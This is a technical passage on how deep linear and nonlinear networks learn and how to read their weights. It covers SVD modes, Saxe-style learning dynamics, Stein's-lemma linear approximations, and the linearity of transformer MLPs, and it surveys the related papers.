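Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, studied a network with two weight matrices, W₁ and W₂, and a hidden layer of k units between them. The hidden layer limits the rank of the product W₂W₁ to k, so the network usually can't reach the regression solution W*.

The best it can do follows from Lemma 4. The regression error y − W*x is uncorrelated with x, so for any other map M

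E‖y − Mx‖² = E‖y − W*x‖² + E‖(W* − M)x‖².

Only the last term depends on M, and it is the quantity that Lemma 4 minimises. The best map is therefore ŨₖŨₖᵀW*, where Ũₖ holds the top k principal directions of the output of W*. The second-moment matrix of that output is

W*CW*ᵀ = ΣyxC⁻¹Σxy,

with Σxy the transpose of Σyx. Baldi and Hornik express their result through the top eigenvectors of this matrix, and by Lemma 3 these are the left singular vectors of W*C^(1/2). In other words, a linear bottleneck at its minimum has computed the data-weighted SVD of the regression map and dropped all but k terms. If the previous section's example layer supplies the targets, a network with one hidden unit ends up with the same rank-one matrix that Lemma 4 gave.

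They also prove that every local minimum of the error is a global minimum if C is invertible and the eigenvalues of ΣyxC⁻¹Σxy are positive and distinct. At every other point where the gradient is zero, the network's weights use the wrong eigenvectors, or too few of them, and some small change to the weights lowers the error. There can be many of these saddle points. With ten output directions and three hidden units, there are 119 wrong choices of three eigenvectors. Baldi adds that the saddle points with the lowest error are the hardest to escape, because the error decreases in fewer directions from them.

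Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that every local minimum is global for linear networks of any depth. But deeper networks have flatter saddles, where no direction curves downwards. Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2022), in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, started a five-layer network near both ordinary and flat saddles. The Adam optimiser left the ordinary ones quickly but typically spent many epochs near the flat ones. At a flat saddle, the network computes the best map of some lower rank, so even a network stuck near one has learned the leading data-weighted directions correctly.

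An autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input, so y = x. Then Σyx = C, the regression solution is the identity, and ΣyxC⁻¹Σxy = C. The best bottleneck map is the projection UₖUₖᵀ onto the top k principal components of the inputs (uncentred, unless one subtracts the mean). All k gains of this map equal one, so its plain SVD does not show the components individually. The data-weighted SVD separates them, because its singular values are the square roots of the components' energies.

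### How the modes grow

All of that concerns the end of training. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the path that leads there. For gradient descent with very small steps, the weights of a two-matrix network follow

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σyx − W₂W₁C)

τ dW₂/dt = (Σyx − W₂W₁C)W₁ᵀ,

where τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate. They whiten the inputs, so that C = I, and take the SVD of the input–output correlations, Σyx = Σᵢ sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. Each term is a *mode*. It pairs an input direction v with an output direction u, and its strength s measures how strongly the two go together in the data.

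In general the modes compete for the hidden units, which makes the equations hard to solve. They become easy if the weights start in the form

W₁ = R D₁ Vᵀ and W₂ = U D₂ Rᵀ,

where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal and R is any orthogonal matrix. Substituting this into the first equation gives τ dW₁/dt = R D₂(S − D₂D₁)Vᵀ, which has the same form as W₁. The same happens in the other layer. So the singular vectors stay where they are, and only the diagonal entries change. If a mode has strength p in W₁ and q in W₂, its gain in the whole network is a = pq, and

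τ dp/dt = q(s − a), τ dq/dt = p(s − a).

When p and q start equal they remain equal, and the two equations combine into τ da/dt = 2a(s − a). This is logistic growth, with the solution

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀),

where a₀ is the initial gain. The gain stays near zero for a while, then rises quickly and levels off at s.

A mode of strength s reaches half its final gain at time (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1). With a₀ = 0.001, this is about 1.33τ for a mode with s = 3 and 3.45τ for a mode with s = 1. At time 2τ, the stronger mode has reached 98 per cent of its final gain and the weaker one 5 per cent. Their gains are 2.95 and 0.052, a ratio of 57, although the ratio of their strengths in the data is only 3. Someone who computed the SVD at that time would probably dismiss the weaker mode as noise.

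Depth causes this separation. For a network with L weight matrices, Saxe and colleagues derive

τ da/dt = L a^(2 − 2/L) (s − a),

assuming that the mode starts with equal strength in every layer. Solving this from a₀ = 0.001 gives the following half-learning times.

| Weight matrices | Mode with s = 3 | Mode with s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69τ | 0.69τ |
| 2 | 1.33τ | 3.45τ |
| 3 | 3.14τ | 9.14τ |

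A single layer learns all its modes at the same rate, so the ratios between its gains stay close to their final values throughout training. In deeper networks, a mode's gain depends on both its strength and how long training has run.

Networks normally start from small random weights rather than the special form above. But while the weights are tiny, the term W₂W₁C is negligible and each mode grows roughly as e^(st/τ). The stronger modes therefore outgrow the weaker ones, which turns the weights towards the singular vectors of Σyx before any gain is large enough to notice. Atanasov and colleagues named this silent alignment. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) cite it in *Make Haste Slowly* to support assuming aligned weights when they extend the theory to some ReLU networks.

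Saxe and colleagues checked the formula with 32 orthogonal inputs, each paired with a vector of 1,000 features. A linear network that started from small random weights followed the predicted curves reasonably well. A network with a tanh nonlinearity did too, although they warn that this match probably depends on the problem.

### Plants and animals

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) use four items to illustrate what a mode can mean: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The network receives an item and has to output its properties.

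A small version is easy to work out by hand. Suppose that all four items grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item also has one property of its own: flying, swimming, bark or petals. Give each item its own input unit, and add over the items instead of averaging. Then C = I, and Σyx is simply the table of which item has which property. Its SVD is:

| Strength | Read direction (canary, salmon, oak, rose) | Write direction |
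|---|---|---|
| √7 ≈ 2.65 | (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 | every property, growing most of all |
| √3 ≈ 1.73 | (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 | moving, flying and swimming against roots, bark and petals |
| 1 | (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 | flying against swimming |
| 1 | (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2 | bark against petals |

The mode with strength 1.73 detects whether the item is an animal or a plant and outputs the properties that go with that category. No single input or output unit represents this distinction, so it would be hard to find by looking at weights one at a time.

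The other labels are less secure. The last two modes have equal singular values, so (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 and (1, −1, −1, 1)/2 would serve equally well as read directions, and one of them groups the canary with the oak. "Canary against salmon" is a sensible name, but the SVD alone gives no reason to prefer it.

A single fact can depend on several modes. Whether salmon can fly depends on three. Once learned, the common mode contributes 0.25, the animal mode 0.25 and the canary–salmon mode −0.5, for a correct total of zero. Because the canary–salmon mode is learned last, a two-matrix network starting from a₀ = 0.001 temporarily gives salmon a positive value for flying, which peaks at about 0.38. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to children's temporary false beliefs, such as that worms have bones. A single layer never makes this mistake, because its three contributions grow in proportion and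 always cancel.

How well modes match familiar categories depends on the data. When items form a tree of categories and subcategories, the 2018 paper shows that broad distinctions have larger singular values than fine ones, so a deep linear network learns the broad ones first. When items lie on a ring, with neighbours sharing features, the singular vectors are waves around the ring, and none of them corresponds to an item or group of items.

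The network can also miss weak categories entirely. Saxe and colleagues hide a category of K items and F features in a noisy table of N items and M features. The network recovers nothing of the category unless the signal-to-noise ratio times KF/√(NM) exceeds one. In a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 features with a signal-to-noise ratio of one, a category of 40 items and 40 features is above this threshold, but one of 30 items and 30 features is below it.

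### Reading one layer of a stack

So far the data have determined the product W₂W₁. They do not determine the two layers separately. For any invertible matrix R,

W₂W₁ = (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁),

so putting R after the first layer and R⁻¹ before the second leaves the network's outputs unchanged on every input. A rotation does little damage, since it leaves the gains and read directions of W₁ alone, but a general R changes everything. If W₁ is invertible, choosing R = AW₁⁻¹ turns the first layer into any invertible matrix A we like.

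For example, if both layers are diag(√3, 1), the network computes diag(3, 1). The layers diag(1, 3) and diag(3, 1/3) compute the same function, but the SVD of the first layer ranks the second axis highest instead of the first. We can't tell which ranking is right without knowing how the weights were produced.

Baldi and Hornik noticed this problem in 1989. They expected gradient descent to leave a rather random-looking R between the layers, and thought this explained why earlier simulations of autoencoders had not shown the link with principal components. An attention head has the same freedom between W_O and W_V, which is one reason to analyse their product.

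Fortunately, gradient descent does restrict R. Write G = Σyx − W₂W₁C. From the two equations for the weights,

τ d(W₁W₁ᵀ)/dt = W₂ᵀGW₁ᵀ + W₁GᵀW₂ = τ d(W₂ᵀW₂)/dt.

The difference W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ therefore never changes, whatever the inputs. Saxe and colleagues give the single-mode version, in which p² − q² is constant.

If the difference is zero, the layers are *balanced*, and W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ. The eigenvectors of W₁W₁ᵀ are the first layer's write directions, and those of W₂ᵀW₂ are the second layer's read directions. In a balanced network, the two layers therefore have the same non-zero gains, and the first layer's write directions match the second layer's read directions, except that directions with equal gains are not uniquely determined. The whole network then has the same read directions as the first layer.

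Small initial weights make this nearly true, because the difference keeps its small initial size while the weights grow. Suppose neither layer starts with a squared gain above 0.01, and the second layer's squared gains grow to 3 and 1. By the bound from Yu and colleagues in the previous section, the top write direction of the first layer is then within about 0.6 degrees of the top read direction of the second. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, also helps by shrinking the difference. Because it favours small weights, it favours the balanced pair in the example above, which has a total squared weight of 8, against about 19 for the other pair.

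Large initial weights remove the guarantee. Saxe and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of networks on the same task and measured how similar each network's hidden activations were for every pair of items. When trained from small random weights, two networks reached almost the same similarities even though their individual hidden units differed. When trained from large ones, they learned the same input-output map but with different similarities. With one input unit per item, the table of similarities is W₁ᵀW₁, which contains only the read directions and squared gains of the first layer. The experiment therefore directly tests whether the read side of the SVD is reproducible, and shows that it is not when the initial weights are large.

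The conservation law is exact only for infinitely small gradient steps. With larger steps it holds only approximately, and with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's update separately, it may not hold at all.

### What training cannot change

One result about linear layers survives nonlinearities elsewhere in the network.

*Lemma 5. Let z = Wx + b be a layer anywhere in a differentiable network. The gradient of the loss with respect to W is an average of outer products δxᵀ, where δ is the gradient with respect to z. If v is at right angles to every input that the layer receives during training, gradient descent leaves Wv unchanged, and with weight decay it only shrinks Wv.*

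The claim follows from the form of the gradient. The weight Wᵢⱼ affects the loss only by adding Wᵢⱼxⱼ to zᵢ, so its gradient is δᵢxⱼ, which is the (i, j) entry of δxᵀ. A step with learning rate η and weight decay λ replaces W by (1 − ηλ)W − η E[δxᵀ]. Since xᵀv = 0, the last term vanishes when we multiply by v, so after n steps Wv is (1 − ηλ)ⁿ times its initial value.

Each row of the total update is thus a weighted sum of inputs. For example, if a pixel is black, with value zero, in every training image, its weights keep their random starting values or decay towards zero. If that pixel is nonzero in a new image, the layer's response to it is unrelated to the task. Similarly, the columns of the update are weighted sums of the vectors δ, so training changes the layer's output only in directions that affect the loss.

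With plenty of varied data, few directions are exactly at right angles to every input. A weaker version still applies. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

‖E[δxᵀ]v‖ ≤ √(E‖δ‖²) √(vᵀCv),

so a direction with little input energy can receive only a small gradient. The inputs that count are all those the layer has received at any stage, including early ones that the preceding layers no longer produce.

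Adam is again an exception. If every input is a multiple of (1, 2), every row of the gradient is too. But Adam's first step has nearly the same size for every weight, so it moves each row along (1, 1) or (−1, −1), outside the span of the inputs. Lemma 5 is still a useful guide for a network trained with Adam, but it isn't guaranteed to hold.

*The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (Yaras, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes how much of each weight matrix changes during training, assuming whitened inputs and layers that each start as an orthogonal matrix times a small number ε. If Σyx has rank r, learning takes place in a subspace of at most 2r dimensions in each layer. The other singular vectors keep their initial directions and all have the same singular value, which stays close to ε or decays to zero under weight decay. In a three-layer network of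 width 30 trained on a task of rank 3, at least 24 of the 30 pairs of singular vectors in each layer contain no information about the task. Throughout training, the unchanged output directions of each layer are the unchanged input directions of the next.

These 24 pairs show that layers can agree on a direction that has no meaning. It is safer to check that a direction's gain has clearly risen above its level at initialisation before naming it.

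### When the inputs are correlated

Whitening hides the role of C in learning. Saxe and colleagues relax it in one case, where the read directions of Σyx are also principal directions of the inputs, so that C = VDVᵀ with D diagonal. Equivalently, C commutes with ΣyxᵀΣyx. The modes still separate, and one with input energy d follows

τ da/dt = 2a(s − da).

A mode's gain approaches s/d, the regression solution, but its initial growth depends only on s. The modes learned first therefore don't always end with the largest gains. For example, starting from a₀ = 0.001, a mode with s = 3 and d = 9 reaches half its final gain of 1/3 at 0.97τ, while a mode with s = 1 and d = 0.5 reaches half its final gain of 2 at 3.80τ.

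Saxe and colleagues found that the assumption holds approximately for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, but there is no reason to expect it to hold in general. Jarvis and colleagues also use the assumption in their analysis. They note that one can still derive equations for learning without it, but the equations then include an extra matrix multiplication that mixes the modes.

The mixing rotates the read directions during training. For example, a single layer can start at zero and train on targets produced by the previous section's example layer, W* = diag(2, 1) with C = [[1, 2], [2, 9]]. Its weights then follow W(t) = W*(I − e^(−Ct/τ)), and its top read direction moves as follows.

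| Time | Top read direction | Angle from the final direction |
|---|---|---|
| just after the start | (0.26, 0.97) | 75° |
| 0.5τ | (0.38, 0.92) | 68° |
| τ | (0.60, 0.80) | 53° |
| 2τ | (0.95, 0.30) | 17° |
| end of training | (1, 0) | 0° |

At first W is proportional to Σyx = W*C, so its rows are patterns, but by the end of training they are filters. In between, the top read direction leans towards the inputs' main principal component, (0.23, 0.97), because the layer learns fastest in the directions where the inputs have the most energy. A label assigned at time τ would be badly wrong by the end of training, even though the targets and the data never changed.

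Hacohen and Weinshall (2021), in *Principal Components Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, show that deep linear networks with very wide hidden layers behave in the same way. Early in training, after n steps with learning rate μ, the weights along a principal component with eigenvalue d are

(1 − μdL)ⁿ × initial weights + [1 − (1 − μdL)ⁿ] × best weights,

where L is again the number of weight matrices. The speed depends on d and not on the labels. Suppose one component has a thousand times the energy of another. By the time the network has covered 99.9 per cent of the distance to the best weights along the stronger component, it has covered about 0.7 per cent along the weaker one. What it reads along the weaker component is still almost entirely initialisation, much as Lemma 5 would suggest.

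This is compatible with Saxe's result that learning speed depends on s, which does involve the targets, because the two analyses start from different weights. Hacohen and Weinshall use wide layers with weights of ordinary size, and the deep network then learns almost like a single layer. Saxe's modes start from tiny weights and have to grow in two layers at once. Saxe also assumes whitened inputs, which give every component the same energy and so remove the effect that Hacohen and Weinshall study.

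They tested the wide-layer approximation on ten linear networks with four hidden layers of width 1,024, trained on images of small mammals. It held for much of training and began to fail only after the networks had reached their best test accuracy. They also found that convolutional networks tend to learn images in an order similar to that of linear networks. Whitening reduces the consistency of this order between networks but doesn't eliminate it, so principal components are only part of the explanation.

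The latest extension, *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (Bhandarkar and Hanin, 2026), calculates how a single gradient step changes the similarities between hidden representations in an infinitely wide, deep linear network with one output. In every layer, the step adds one new component, which measures each input along the direction Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. Up to scale, this is the pattern E[yx] from the first row of the table above. The component's strength grows with depth, in the proportions 1, 5, 14 over the first three layers.

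Bhandarkar and Hanin then test whether the new component improves predictions. They fit a ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) to the hidden representations. For isotropic inputs, this never predicts better than a well-tuned ridge regression on the original inputs. The hidden representations can help when the inputs vary unusually strongly along one direction that also predicts the target. With one training example for every five input dimensions and very strong variation along that direction, they prove an advantage once the effective signal-to-noise ratio exceeds about 0.06.

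## What a nonlinearity changes

In an MLP, a function f acts on each neuron separately after W_in, so the layer computes

h = f(Wx + b).

The SVD still splits Wx into terms σᵢ(vᵢᵀx)uᵢ, but f acts on their sum, one neuron at a time. Suppose a layer has two neurons and a single write direction u = (1, −1)/√2, and f is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output then lies along (1, 0) when vᵀx is positive and along (0, 1) when it is negative, but never along u.

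Dittmer, King and Maass (2018), in *Singular Values for ReLU Layers*, write a ReLU layer without biases as

ReLU(Wx) = D(x) U S Vᵀx,

where D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. D(x) stands between the write directions and the rest of the network, and it changes with the input.

The nonlinearity affects the read directions less. Whatever f is, h depends on x only through Wx, and so only on the measurements vᵢᵀx with non-zero gains. The order of the gains is less reliable. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network still computes the same function, because ReLU(10z) = 10 ReLU(z). But the gains of W_in change, and usually its read directions do too.

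### The average slope of each neuron

We can still ask which linear map Ax + a best approximates h in mean squared error, and whether A has the same singular vectors as W.

*Lemma 6. If x is Gaussian with mean zero, the best linear approximation of f(Wx + b) has slope matrix A = DW, where D is diagonal and its entry dⱼ is the average slope f′ at neuron j.*

Take one neuron with weights w and bias b, and let z = wᵀx, with variance s² = wᵀCw. By ordinary regression, its row of A is C⁻¹E[x f(z + b)], written as a column. A Gaussian x equals (Cw/s²)z plus a remainder that is independent of z and has mean zero, so

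E[x f(z + b)] = Cw E[z f(z + b)]/s².

Stein's lemma, which follows from integration by parts against the normal density, gives E[z f(z + b)] = s²E[f′(z + b)]. Both s² and C cancel, leaving w times the average slope of f. Engineers call the result for a single distorted signal Bussgang's theorem.

If the inputs have mean μ, we can subtract μ from them and add Wμ to the bias. A layer without biases can therefore have large effective biases, which matters in language models because their activations often have large means.

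For a ReLU, dⱼ is the fraction of inputs on which neuron j is active. If the effective biases are zero, every neuron is active half the time, so D is half the identity and the best linear map is W/2, which has the same singular vectors as W and half the gains. This holds for non-Gaussian inputs too, as long as x and −x are equally likely, because ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2 and |z| is then uncorrelated with x. The same argument applies to GELU and SiLU, smooth relatives of the ReLU that are common in language models, because each equals z/2 plus a function that takes the same value at z and −z.

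With Gaussian inputs, z/2 has variance s²/4 and |z|/2 has variance (1 − 2/π)s²/4. The linear part, z/2, therefore explains 1/(2 − 2/π), or about 73 per cent, of the variance of each ReLU neuron. Biases change this share considerably.

| Inputs on which the neuron is active | Variance the linear part explains |
|---|---|
| 98% | 99% |
| 84% | 94% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 16% | 37% |
| 2% | 9% |

A neuron that is active on 2 per cent of inputs may be easy to interpret, but a linear approximation mostly misses it.

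### When biases turn the read directions

Unequal biases give the neurons unequal slopes, and then DW generally has different singular vectors from W. Let C = I and

W = (1/√2)[[2, 1], [2, −1]].

The read directions of W are the two axes, with gains 2 and 1. Suppose the neurons have biases of about 2.03 and −2.03, which make the first active on 90 per cent of inputs and the second on 10 per cent. Then D = diag(0.9, 0.1) and

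DW = (1/√2)[[1.8, 0.9], [0.2, −0.1]].

Its top read direction is (0.90, 0.44), about 26 degrees from the (1, 0) given by the SVD of W. The new direction is almost exactly the first neuron's weight vector, because the second neuron is rarely active. The top write direction differs from the SVD's by 41 degrees.

The layer in this example is still close to linear. DW explains 94 per cent of its output variance, because the first neuron produces most of that variance and is nearly always active. A layer can therefore be nearly linear even when the SVD of its weight matrix gives the wrong directions. It is safer to decompose the fitted map A, or AC^(1/2) when the inputs are not isotropic.

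*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) uses Stein's lemma to approximate a whole MLP. In this report's notation, the approximation has slope matrix W_out D W_in. How well it fits depends on W_out as well as on the neurons. For example, two bias-free ReLU neurons with weights w and −w are each 73 per cent linear on Gaussian inputs, but the difference of their outputs is exactly wᵀx, and their sum is |wᵀx|, which has no linear part. An MLP built from such neurons can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent linear.

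Belrose and Rigg also tested whether a real network depends on the singular vectors of its linear approximation. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer on MNIST, modelled the images as a mixture of one Gaussian per digit, and took the SVD of the resulting 10-output linear map. Removing the map's top four read directions from the test images brought the ReLU network's accuracy below 50 per cent. Removing all ten, out of 784 input dimensions, left accuracy close to chance, although a person could still read the digits. The nonlinear network's accuracy therefore depends causally on these directions, at least on a simple task whose inputs a Gaussian mixture describes well.

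### A test for near-linear layers

Trained activations are rarely Gaussian, so for a real layer it is better to fit A and a by least squares on its actual inputs and outputs. The fraction of output variance that the fit explains on held-out data is

R² = 1 − E‖h − Ax − a‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖².

A layer is near-linear if the best linear fit to its outputs, with an intercept, explains a fraction of their variance close to one. A fraction of 0.73 isn't strong evidence of near-linearity, since a layer of ReLUs with random weights and no biases reaches it on zero-mean Gaussian inputs.

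*How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) applied this test to every MLP in three small language models and showed that the result depends heavily on the fitting method. For the second MLP of GPT-2, a linear map trained for 3,000 steps of gradient descent reached an R² of only about 0.25, while the exact least-squares solution reached 0.95. The variance of this MLP's inputs is about 3 × 10⁷ times larger along the strongest direction than along the weakest, and gradient descent is slow along weak directions, as the previous section described. A poorly trained linear map can therefore make a layer look far more nonlinear than it is.

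### Are transformer blocks almost linear?

In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) compared the residual stream before and after each layer of several language models, including GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM models. They centred both sets of vectors, scaled each set to unit Frobenius norm, and found the linear map between them with the smallest squared error. One minus this error equals R², which was close to 0.99.

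Most of this score can come from the residual connection. The new stream is x + F(x), where F is the contribution of the layer, and a linear map reproduces x exactly. All of the error therefore comes from F, so

R² of the stream = 1 − (1 − R² of F) × (variance of F / variance of the new stream).

If F has 1 per cent of the new stream's variance, the stream's linearity score is at least 0.99 even when F has no linear part. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that layers contribute vectors of small norm, and that the score drops markedly once they subtract the old stream. They acknowledge that the linearity is less straightforward than it first appears. The linearity claimed in their title describes the stream much better than the computation each layer adds.

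The score of F covers a whole layer, including attention. A linear map applied to only one token's vector cannot reproduce what an attention head copied from other tokens, even if the copying was linear. Testing the MLP alone avoids this problem.

*How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) fitted linear maps to the feed-forward contributions in BERT and explained 40 to 70 per cent of the variance, depending on the layer. Whipp's results vary more. In GPT-2, R² is 0.996 for the third MLP but 0.22 for the ninth. In Pythia-160m, which has the same width, depth and activation function, they are 0.66 and 0.82. In llama-160m, which uses a gated MLP, R² ranges from 0.37 to 0.98. Whipp concludes that linearity is a property of the trained block, not of the architecture. One would expect this if W_out can either cancel or reinforce the nonlinear parts of the neurons.

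The profiles were similar on encyclopedia text, *Moby-Dick* and a book of mathematical puzzles, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99 between corpora. Individual values are less stable. Whipp reports 0.67 for the eleventh MLP of GPT-2 in the main survey, 0.74 with about twice as many tokens and 0.43 in cross-validation.

A high R² can also reflect a good fit on only a few output coordinates with very large variance, so Whipp computed R² separately for each output coordinate and took the median. The "effective rank" below is the smallest rank at which a linear map reaches 90 per cent of the full R². The last column gives the increase in perplexity when the linear map replaces the MLP.

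| MLP | R² | Median R² per coordinate | Effective rank | Added perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, first | 0.79 | 0.63 | 202 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2, second | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Pythia-160m, first | 0.92 | 0.89 | 376 | 52 |
| llama-160m, first | 0.96 | 0.68 | 193 | 76 |

The second MLP of GPT-2 scores 0.95 mainly because one output direction dominates. A label for that direction could be sound, but the score is almost no evidence for labels of the other directions. The two MLPs at the bottom of the table are linear across many directions, yet replacing them with linear maps badly damages the model, so the small part that the maps miss must matter to later layers. Before any replacement, perplexity on this text is 64 for GPT-2 and 41 for llama-160m.

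Whipp also tested two MLPs of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and found R² values of only 0.04 to 0.07. For the median coordinate, the map predicted worse than a constant. Overfitting can also produce such low scores when a map has 2,048 input coordinates and limited data, so the results are weak evidence about larger models. Whipp treats them as only a rough indication.

Training seems to make networks less linear. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the average linearity of the stream falls during pretraining, although fine-tuning raised the linearity of the layers' own contributions in all seven models and four tasks they tested. In Belrose and Rigg's MNIST network, the error of the linear approximation began to rise sharply between 500 and 1,000 steps and kept rising until about step 4,000, while the error of a quadratic approximation stayed nearly constant. The linear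 theory of the previous section therefore probably describes early training best. One part of it extends further, since Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* that training still changes the weights mostly within a small subspace. This was clearer with smooth functions such as GELU than with ReLU.

### Singular values for ReLU layers

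Another approach is to redefine singular values so that they include the ReLU. For a matrix, the (k+1)th singular value is the smallest worst-case error that any rank-k matrix can achieve on inputs of length at most one. Dittmer and colleagues keep this definition but measure the error after the ReLU:

sₖ = min over L of rank at most k, max over ‖x‖ ≤ 1, of ‖ReLU(Wx) − ReLU(Lx)‖.

Applying the ReLU to two vectors never moves them further apart, so sₖ is at most σₖ₊₁, but it can be smaller. For example, if two neurons read the same single input with weights 1 and −1, then σ₁ = √2. The neurons are never active together, so the longest ReLU output for an input of length one has length 1, and s₀ = 1.

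For layers with biases, Dittmer and colleagues take the maximum over a dataset instead of the unit ball. The exact values appear intractable in general, so they train a low-rank layer to imitate the original and use its largest error as an approximate upper bound on them. On small random matrices, this bound was often well below the ordinary singular values.

They then used the idea to compress a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. They repeatedly removed the smallest singular value from whichever layer this harmed accuracy least, retraining from time to time. Accuracy started at about 52 per cent and stayed above 50 until the three weight matrices had ranks of 18, 8 and 6. Ordinary ReLU networks with a similar number of parameters reached only about 40 per cent.

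This suggests that a ReLU layer may need far fewer directions than it has neurons. But ReLU singular values are defined without singular vectors, and Dittmer and colleagues see no straightforward way to generalise the full decomposition. The method can therefore help estimate how many directions a layer needs, but it doesn't identify those directions so that they can be labelled.

### Switched projections and the Jacobian

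For a single input, we can turn a ReLU network into an exactly equivalent linear one by deleting the inactive neurons. Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson (2019), in *Switched linear projections for neural network interpretability*, use this to write any neuron's activity before the ReLU as one weight vector times the network's input, plus a bias. For two layers, the combined matrix is W₂D(x)W₁, where D(x) is a diagonal matrix with ones for active neurons and zeros for inactive ones.

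This matrix is the Jacobian, which holds the derivative of every output with respect to every input. Its leading right singular vector is the direction in which a small input change of a given size moves the output furthest. In a ReLU network, the same linear formula holds for every input that activates the same set of neurons. With a smooth activation function such as GELU, the Jacobian gives only a linear approximation near one input.

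The layer with D = diag(0.9, 0.1) shows how much the answer can vary between inputs.

| Active neurons | Share of inputs | Top read direction of the Jacobian |
|---|---|---|
| first only | about 80% | (0.89, 0.45) |
| both | about 10% | (1, 0) |
| neither | about 10% | none, since the Jacobian is zero |

The second neuron is active alone on fewer than one input in a thousand. The SVD of W gives the correct direction only for inputs that activate both neurons.

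By Stein's lemma, the average Jacobian over Gaussian inputs is the best linear approximation of the whole function. Lemma 6 is the single-layer case. The average is a fair summary of the Jacobians if their singular vectors are similar across inputs, but Jacobians that differ greatly can cancel when averaged. For |wᵀx|, the gradient is w on half the inputs and −w on the other half, so the average is zero even though the function depends on the same direction everywhere.

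Szymanski and colleagues use the SVD somewhat differently. For one image, they divide each neuron's activity into contributions from individual pixels, put these contributions into a matrix, and take its singular vectors as patterns. Doing this separately for active and inactive neurons helps to show what in the image switched a neuron off. Inactive neurons make up on average 48 per cent of the neurons in VGG16, a large image classifier, and over 80 per cent in a smaller convolutional network.

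They also compared the patterns from a trained network with those from an untrained one. The top pattern was highly correlated between the two networks, and they describe it as an echo of the input image. The next two patterns differed much more. Without this comparison, a reader could easily mistake the outline of an object in the top pattern for something the network had learned.

### Gated MLPs

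Many recent language models use gated MLPs, in which each hidden unit multiplies two measurements of the input:

hⱼ = g(pⱼᵀx) × (qⱼᵀx).

The first factor is the gate. The function g is often SiLU, and the layer is then called SwiGLU. A simple correction is to replace each gate with its average over the data, which turns the layer into a linear map with rows E[g(pⱼᵀx)] qⱼ. The study of tiled SVDs in the next section uses average gates.

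Belrose and Rigg's method also covers gated units, and it shows when this correction falls short. For Gaussian inputs with mean zero, Stein's lemma gives the slope of one unit as

E[g(pᵀx)] q + E[g′(pᵀx) qᵀx] p.

The average gate accounts for only the first term. The second term is zero if pᵀx and qᵀx are uncorrelated. With a ReLU gate, if both measurements have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, the slope is about 0.40(q + ρp), so a correlation of 0.5 adds a term along p half as large as the one along q. These correlations are easy to check because pᵀCq gives each of them up to scale.

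### Bilinear MLPs

If we drop g altogether, each hidden unit is a product of two linear measurements. Such a layer is called *bilinear*, and its weights allow an exact decomposition. Choose an output direction u. Each hidden unit computes (pⱼᵀx)(qⱼᵀx), which is a quadratic function of x, so the output along u is a weighted sum of quadratic functions. We can therefore write it as xᵀQx for one symmetric matrix Q. Its eigendecomposition gives

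xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁ᵀx)² + λ₂(v₂ᵀx)² + …

The eigenvectors are orthogonal read directions that don't interact with one another. For example, a unit that computes x₁x₂ has eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 with eigenvalues 1/2 and −1/2. The two terms cancel when only x₁ is present, and only the positive term remains when both inputs are present and equal. A pair of eigenvalues of similar size and opposite sign can therefore act as a logical AND.

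A bilinear layer without biases gives the same output for x and −x. If both inputs are equally likely, the best linear approximation is a constant, so R² is zero and the layer fails the near-linearity test. A low R² rules out treating the layer as linear, but a different decomposition may still work.

*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms et al., 2025) tested the eigenvectors on images and text. On MNIST, the top eigenvector for a digit usually resembled the digit or one of its strokes. Top eigenvectors from different training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit preserved almost all of the accuracy. Models trained without added noise had eigenvectors that focused on isolated pixels near the edge of the image. Pearce and colleagues attribute these eigenvectors to overfitting and used them to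 construct perturbations that made the model misclassify images. Many of the pixels near the edge are rarely active, and Lemma 5 gives another reason to distrust weights on such inputs.

A public interpretability challenge provided a task with a known answer, in which a network had to decide whether an image was similar to a hidden target image or to its negative. A bilinear model trained on this task had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector showed the target, and the other eigenvalues were close to zero. This is a clear success, but the method could not analyse the network that the challenge supplied, because that network was not bilinear.

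For language, they trained transformers with bilinear MLPs and chose the output directions with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to express activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. A single eigenvector predicted the strength of an output feature with an average correlation of about 0.65. With two eigenvectors, most features had a correlation above 0.75. These figures include only inputs on which the feature was active.

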